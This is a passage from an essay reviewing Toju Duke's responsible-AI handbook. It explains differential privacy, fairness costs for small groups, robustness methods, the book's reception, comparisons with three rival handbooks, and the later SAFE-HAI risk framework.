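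3. Each phone sends back the changes to its model, but not the messages.
4. The server averages the changes and updates the central model.
5. The server repeats the process with another group.

If one number in the model is 2.0 and three phones change it to 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9, a plain average makes the new value 2.1.

Federated learning controls where the data is stored, but a team needs a second method to limit what the model reveals. The typical mistake is to assume that federated learning alone keeps the messages safe. The changes to the model depend on the messages, and the finished model may have memorised some of them. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that researchers have extracted training data from language and image models.

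### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy sets that limit. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

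A survey technique called randomised response shows how this works. A company asks 1,000 employees whether they have ever lied on a CV. Each employee privately draws a random instruction to answer truthfully, with probability 3/4, or falsely, with probability 1/4. Someone who has lied says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

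Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 have lied. About 150 of them say "yes", as do about 200 of the other 800, which makes 350. If *p* is the true share and *r* is the share who say "yes", then *r* = 0.25 + 0.5*p*, so

*p* = 2(*r* − 0.25) = 2(0.35 − 0.25) = 20%.

The company learns the total but not who lied. Of the 350 people who said "yes", only 150, or 43%, had actually lied. The protection weakens if the company asks again with fresh randomness, because the epsilons add up. Two rounds give a total epsilon of 2.2, and after many rounds each person's most frequent answer is probably the truth.

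The random answers also make the estimate less precise, especially for small groups. The typical error is about 2.7 percentage points for all 1,000 employees but about 12 points for a department of 50, where an estimate of 20% would be almost useless.

### The cost to small groups

Training a private model has a similar problem. The usual method calculates how much each example would change the model, shrinks any change above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested it on images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit, then compared the results for 8 with those for 2:

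| | Accuracy on 2 (common) | Accuracy on 8 (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 97% |
| Private training (ε = 6.23) | 98% | 77% |

The error rate on 2s rose from 1% to 2%, while on 8s it rose from 3% to 23%. Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. These required large changes to the model, which the method shrank and then obscured with noise. With shrinking or noise alone, accuracy on 8s was 93%, so most of the damage came from combining them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in gender classification, where accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces. Class size was not the only factor, since the private model still did well on reptiles, a fairly small class, in a test on wildlife photographs.

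In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment and found a larger gap. Accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on 8s and by 7 on the other digits. But they caution against assuming that small groups always lose more, since earlier work on recognising emotions had found no consistent direction. Their remedy adjusts the shrinking for each group so that all lose the same amount of accuracy, but it gives weaker privacy to groups that are harder to learn from.

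Berrada and colleagues avoided most of the loss by first training a model on public images, then using private training only to adapt it to chest X-rays. Duke covers this approach, a form of transfer learning, in chapter 9. On one X-ray dataset, the model's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 89.24% with private training and 89.97% without. On another, private training did not systematically widen the gaps between groups by age, sex and race, though results for the smallest groups varied more. The main results used ε = 8, a loose limit, since e⁸ is about 3,000. With ε = 1, the score on the first dataset fell to 86.34%.

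The effect also depends on the data. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) reports tests on five datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset about predictions of reoffending, the gap in selection rates between groups was 24 percentage points under strong privacy and 7 under weak privacy. On the Adult census dataset, the gap stayed between 16 and 22 points.

Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* that, for simple bell-shaped data, noise can widen the gap between groups, leave it unchanged or narrow it. They score each group by how easily the best possible model could tell its positive cases from its negative ones. A narrower gap is not always an improvement, because noise can close it by making both groups' scores worse. In one example, the scores start at about 11.5 and 0.42, and enough noise lowers both to about 0.34.

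Duke was right to include a heading on this trade-off. The practical response for a team is to train the model with and without privacy protections and compare accuracy for each group, as model cards do.

### Three ways to make a model robust

Duke (2023), in *Robustness*, begins with protection from cyberattacks but then defines robustness more broadly, as the stability of a model's performance. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, separate deliberate attacks from ordinary changes, such as new lighting or a different kind of customer. The methods in Duke's chapter 9 address different parts of this problem.

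**Data balancing** stops a model from ignoring rare cases. If 900 past applicants were rejected and 100 hired, a model that rejects everyone is 90% accurate. The team can include each hired applicant nine times, so that both outcomes count equally. The copies contain no new information, though, and the model may memorise them. They also distort its estimates. An applicant given a 50% chance of being hired now has a real chance of about 10%, and the team has to correct for this. Balancing also conflicts with the private training in chapter 8. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the two cannot simply be combined, because nine copies give one person more influence than the privacy limit assumes. This rules out the obvious remedy for small groups, which private training hurts most.

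**Data augmentation** adds altered copies of examples, such as rotated or cropped photographs, so that the model learns to ignore changes that should not matter. It takes extra computing time, and it fails when a change does matter. For example, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, but the copy keeps the label "6". Someone who knows the subject should check a sample of the altered examples before training.

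**Adversarial training** prepares a model for deliberate attacks. Small random changes to the inputs tend to cancel out, but an attacker can make them all push the same way. Suppose a model adds up 100 inputs, each multiplied by 0.1. Changing every input by 0.05 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.05. If an attacker chooses every direction to raise the score, it rises by 0.5, ten times as much. In adversarial training, software searches for the small change to each example that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered example with the correct label.

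If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing. The model often becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs, and it may still fail against kinds of attack not used in training.

"Adversarial training" has another meaning, which may be the one Duke intends, since the heading comes shortly after one on reducing bias. In this method, developers train a second model to predict an attribute such as a person's gender from what the first model has learned, and they train the first model until those predictions fail. The Turing Way describes using this method for both privacy and bias. The method does nothing to stop someone from altering an input to fool the model, so a team that reports "adversarial training" in a model card should state which kind it used.

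## How the book was received and how it compares with other handbooks

More than three years after publication, no independent reviews, reader ratings or scholarly citation counts for Duke's book have turned up. Their absence is not evidence that the book is bad, since many practical handbooks are never reviewed and the engineers who use them seldom write the papers that would cite them. But it means there is only indirect evidence of how readers have received the book.

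### Access counts and university courses

Springer's page for chapter 7, *Explainability*, showed 489 accesses on 18 October 2025, 26 months after publication, or about 19 a month. The figure does not show how many people read the chapter, since one person may open the page several times and the count excludes anyone with a printed copy. Without figures for the other chapters or for a rival book, it is hard to say whether 489 is high or low.

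Great British Speakers, which takes bookings for Duke's talks, says that universities worldwide have adopted the book as essential reading, but it names only one, the University of Pavia in Italy. Duke's later co-author, Paolo Giudici, is a professor of statistics there, according to the OECD profile *Paolo Giudici*. No public syllabus listing the book has turned up, at Pavia or elsewhere. The outline of a related doctoral course at Pavia, *AI Risk Management* (2024), names no textbook. Emanuela Raffinetti taught the three-day course in November 2024, using the statistical software R to measure accuracy, robustness, fairness and explainability.

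The agency's claim may still be true, since lecturers often give out reading lists in class. But use at a co-author's university would be weaker evidence of the book's standing than use at a university with no connection to Duke. The University of Southern Indiana's library has an electronic copy, so students there can read the book, but this doesn't show that any course requires it.

### Press coverage and promotion

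Most of the press coverage is about Duke and her work. The Silicon Republic and Future Medicine interviews came out before the book. The Record's *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms* introduces her as a former Google manager and the founder of Diverse AI, then covers her work and the failings of facial recognition.

The technology news site Verdict did draw on the book itself. It reports Duke's argument that the basic problem is the openly available data behind language models, much of which is harmful, and it quotes her view that AI is "not 100% evil". It also passes on her advice that companies should take "baby steps", three of which a team could act on:

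- **Train on synthetic data**, meaning artificial examples. This could supply the women's applications that a hiring dataset lacks. But if the software that generates them has learned from biased recruiters' decisions, it will copy the bias.
- **Put datasets in a public directory.** Outsiders can then find faults, as Prabhu and Birhane did with 80 Million Tiny Images. A company can't do this with real job applications without exposing the applicants, though it could publish the data card.
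- **Test models against benchmarks that match their likely uses.** This is the soundest of the three. Verdict's own examples include a Microsoft tool that guessed people's mood, gender and age. Microsoft found inaccuracies and racial bias and withdrew the tool from its Azure Face service in 2022, but kept it in an app for people with visual impairments.

Verdict quotes nobody except Duke on the book, so the article is closer to publicity than to a review.

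The promotional material adds little evidence about the book. Speakers Associates' *Toju Duke* includes 13 testimonials, all about her talks and panels, and one writer looks forward to her "upcoming book". The agency says the framework she teaches "is the one she ran" at Google. That would count in the book's favour, but the agency gives no results from Google to support the claim.

### Three other handbooks

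Three books published between 2021 and 2023 cover much of the same ground.

*Responsible AI* (December 2023) is by Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu, Jon Whittle and Xiwei Xu, with Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Its core is a catalogue of patterns, which are reusable solutions to problems that keep coming up. The second chapter, *Operationalizing Responsible AI* (2024), shows how they work with the story of a company that wants to sell Robbie, the robot nanny from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. The company's board takes these steps:

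1. It orders a risk assessment (pattern G.12). One way to start is to take a list of ethical principles and imagine what could go wrong under each. The board agrees on how likely and how severe each problem is, and considers what to do about it.
2. It makes ethics training compulsory for everyone on the project (G.13).
3. It sets up an ethics committee (G.10) and recruits a board member with the expertise to chair it. No work on Robbie starts before then.
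4. It requires an evaluation of every component that the company buys from others (G.15).
5. In case it has missed something, it asks outside experts to review the plan and puts the subject on its own agenda every quarter.

The same chapter compares Asimov's three laws of robotics with Australia's eight AI ethics principles. The laws do not cover four of the principles, including fairness and privacy, and only partly cover the other four. A company could check its own draft principles for gaps in the same way. Lu and colleagues also keep an online collection of patterns up to date, which is useful because printed advice in this field soon goes out of date.

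Fleming and Bruce wrote *Responsible Data Science* (2021) for managers who understand data and data scientists who understand business. They divide a project into justification, compilation, preparation, modeling and auditing, and include code that a manager can follow without knowing a programming language. Their main example applies all five stages to COMPAS, a dataset on predictions of reoffending. In the audit, they compare results and errors by group, calculate fairness metrics, investigate why the model is unfair and try to fix it.

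*Responsible AI in the Enterprise*, which Packt published in July 2023, focuses on software toolkits. Two of its ten chapters cover Fairlearn, Microsoft's free package for measuring and reducing unfairness. Another presents a governance framework called AI STEPS FORWARD, with a maturity model (a scale for judging an organisation's progress).

| | Readers | Form of instruction | Measurement | Organisational process |
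|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | Practitioners and policymakers; one bookseller gives the level as "Intermediate-Advanced" | Mainly description, with case studies | Ten fairness definitions, with headings on metrics and tools | Responsibility, principles and accountability |
| Lu and colleagues | Technologists, decision-makers, students and users | Patterns and case studies | About five pages on fairness | Nearly 50 pages on governance by industries, organisations and teams |
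| Fleming and Bruce | Managers and data scientists | Code and worked examples | A chapter of about 50 pages on auditing, and another on neural networks | Five project stages, with less on the wider organisation |
| *Responsible AI in the Enterprise* | Data scientists, engineers, business staff and ethicists | Software toolkits | Three chapters on fairness and explanation tools | A governance framework and the role of executives |

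Page counts and chapter titles show how much space the authors give a topic, not how well they cover it, but the differences between the books are large. Duke covers the widest range of topics in the fewest pages, so she has the least room to show a team how to put any one of them into practice.

### Auditing a hiring model with the four books

Suppose the company with the shortlisting model wants to audit it and has all four books. On the evidence of their contents, these would take the team furthest at each step:

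| Step | Book | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Give someone the power to stop the release | Lu and colleagues | Patterns for a risk committee and a risk assessment |
| Check the old applications and the people who rated them | Duke | Six sources of bias, data cards and the case study on rater diversity |
| Compare results by group | Fleming and Bruce | Code for error rates and fairness metrics |
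| Find the cause of a gap | Fleming and Bruce | A worked search for the cause, and a discussion of when explanations mislead |
| Reduce the gap | Fleming and Bruce | Changes to the training data and to the cut-off score |
| Learn from an outside audit | Lu and colleagues | A chapter on the audit of Reejig, a company that sells hiring software |
| Monitor the model after launch | *Responsible AI in the Enterprise* | A chapter on monitoring, including drift (a gradual change in data or results) |

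Duke's book is the best of the four for only one step, but the next three steps depend on that step. For example, if "qualified" in the old data means that a recruiter liked the person, Fleming and Bruce's code will measure the wrong thing, even though its measurements are precise.

A team also can't apply the COMPAS example directly to hiring. Fleming and Bruce demonstrate changing the cut-off score as one remedy. Suppose a hiring model selects everyone who scores at least 60, including 40 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A but only 12 of the 20 in group B. If lowering group B's cut-off to 50 raises its number to 16, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, though the number of unqualified people selected from group B might rise from 4 to 8. But the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment-related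 tests, so an American company would need a lawyer before trying this. It could instead lower the cut-off for everyone, or remove the input that causes the gap.

The Reejig chapter is the closest match to the task in any of the four books. It describes the audit and the ethical framework behind it, which would help a team that has to brief an auditor. But it also has sections on the benefits of "ethical talent AI" and on Reejig's view of the future, so it is best read as an account favorable to Reejig.

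A team buying only one book for this audit should probably choose Fleming and Bruce's, because most of the work is measurement. But it is the oldest of the books, and its section on auditing language models is only about five pages. If the hiring tool is a chatbot or an agent, the Packt book's last chapter, on foundation models, is a better start, though that book, like Duke's, dates from 2023. For a team that has not yet decided what to worry about, Duke's wider list of topics is more useful than code.

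### *Responsible AI in Practice*

Duke's later book with Giudici, *Responsible AI in Practice* (2025), contains more measurement than the 2023 book. It presents a way of assessing and managing AI risks in 212 pages. Apress calls it "the first practical book on AI risk assessment and management", which is hard to accept because in 2023 Lu and colleagues had already published a risk-assessment pattern and a chapter on risk at the telecoms company Telstra.

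*Responsible AI in Practice* centres on a framework called Safe Human-centered AI, or SAFE-HAI. According to the publisher's description, a team uses it to look for risks under principles that include accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and governance. The book provides a taxonomy of risks drawn from real cases, a scoring rubric, statistical metrics and code. Its chapters separate technical risks, which it treats as internal to the organisation, from ethical risks to people outside. The last chapter applies the framework to a real case.

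Much of the statistics appears to come from Giudici's own research. In the abstract of a talk, Giudici (2025) proposes metrics for sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability, all derived from the Lorenz curve. Economists use this curve to show inequality by plotting the share of total income held by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on, up to everyone.

Rank Graduation Accuracy, one of the metrics in the book, applies the idea to predictions. Suppose four employees have performance ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. A model predicts the order but swaps the two weakest, so from lowest prediction to highest the real ratings run 2, 1, 3, 4. The table shows the share of the total reached after each person:

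| People counted | Highest rating first | Model's order | Lowest rating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The metric divides the total gap between the first two curves by the total gap between the two extremes:

(20 + 40 + 30) / (30 + 40 + 30) = 0.9.

A perfect order scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, the score equals the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Unlike AUC, the newer metric also works for ratings and amounts.

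The metric depends only on the order of people's scores, though. If a model takes ten points off everyone in group B, the order within that group stays the same. A team that calculated the metric separately for each group would see no change, even if hardly anyone from group B now reached the cut-off. The team therefore also has to count who gets selected from each group.

The book also uses Shapley values, which explain a result by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. This helps when an applicant has both a degree and five years' experience and either would be enough, a case that misleads tools that change one input at a time. Whichever input is added first gets all the credit in that order, so each gets half on average.

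Compared with Duke's first book, the new one adds a named framework, a way to score risks, a case that applies the whole framework, and guidance on the EU's AI Act and on standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Sustainability gets its own chapter. The word's meaning varies between sources, as the University of Pavia course uses it for robustness, while the book has separate chapters on sustainability and robustness.

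These additions don't necessarily mean that Duke saw the first book as faulty, since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after that book came out, and Giudici brought his own methods. Speakers Associates describes the new book as an extension of the framework. The new book doesn't replace the first, because none of its ten chapters is devoted to data or the people who label it, the subjects on which Duke's first book adds most to what rival handbooks offer.
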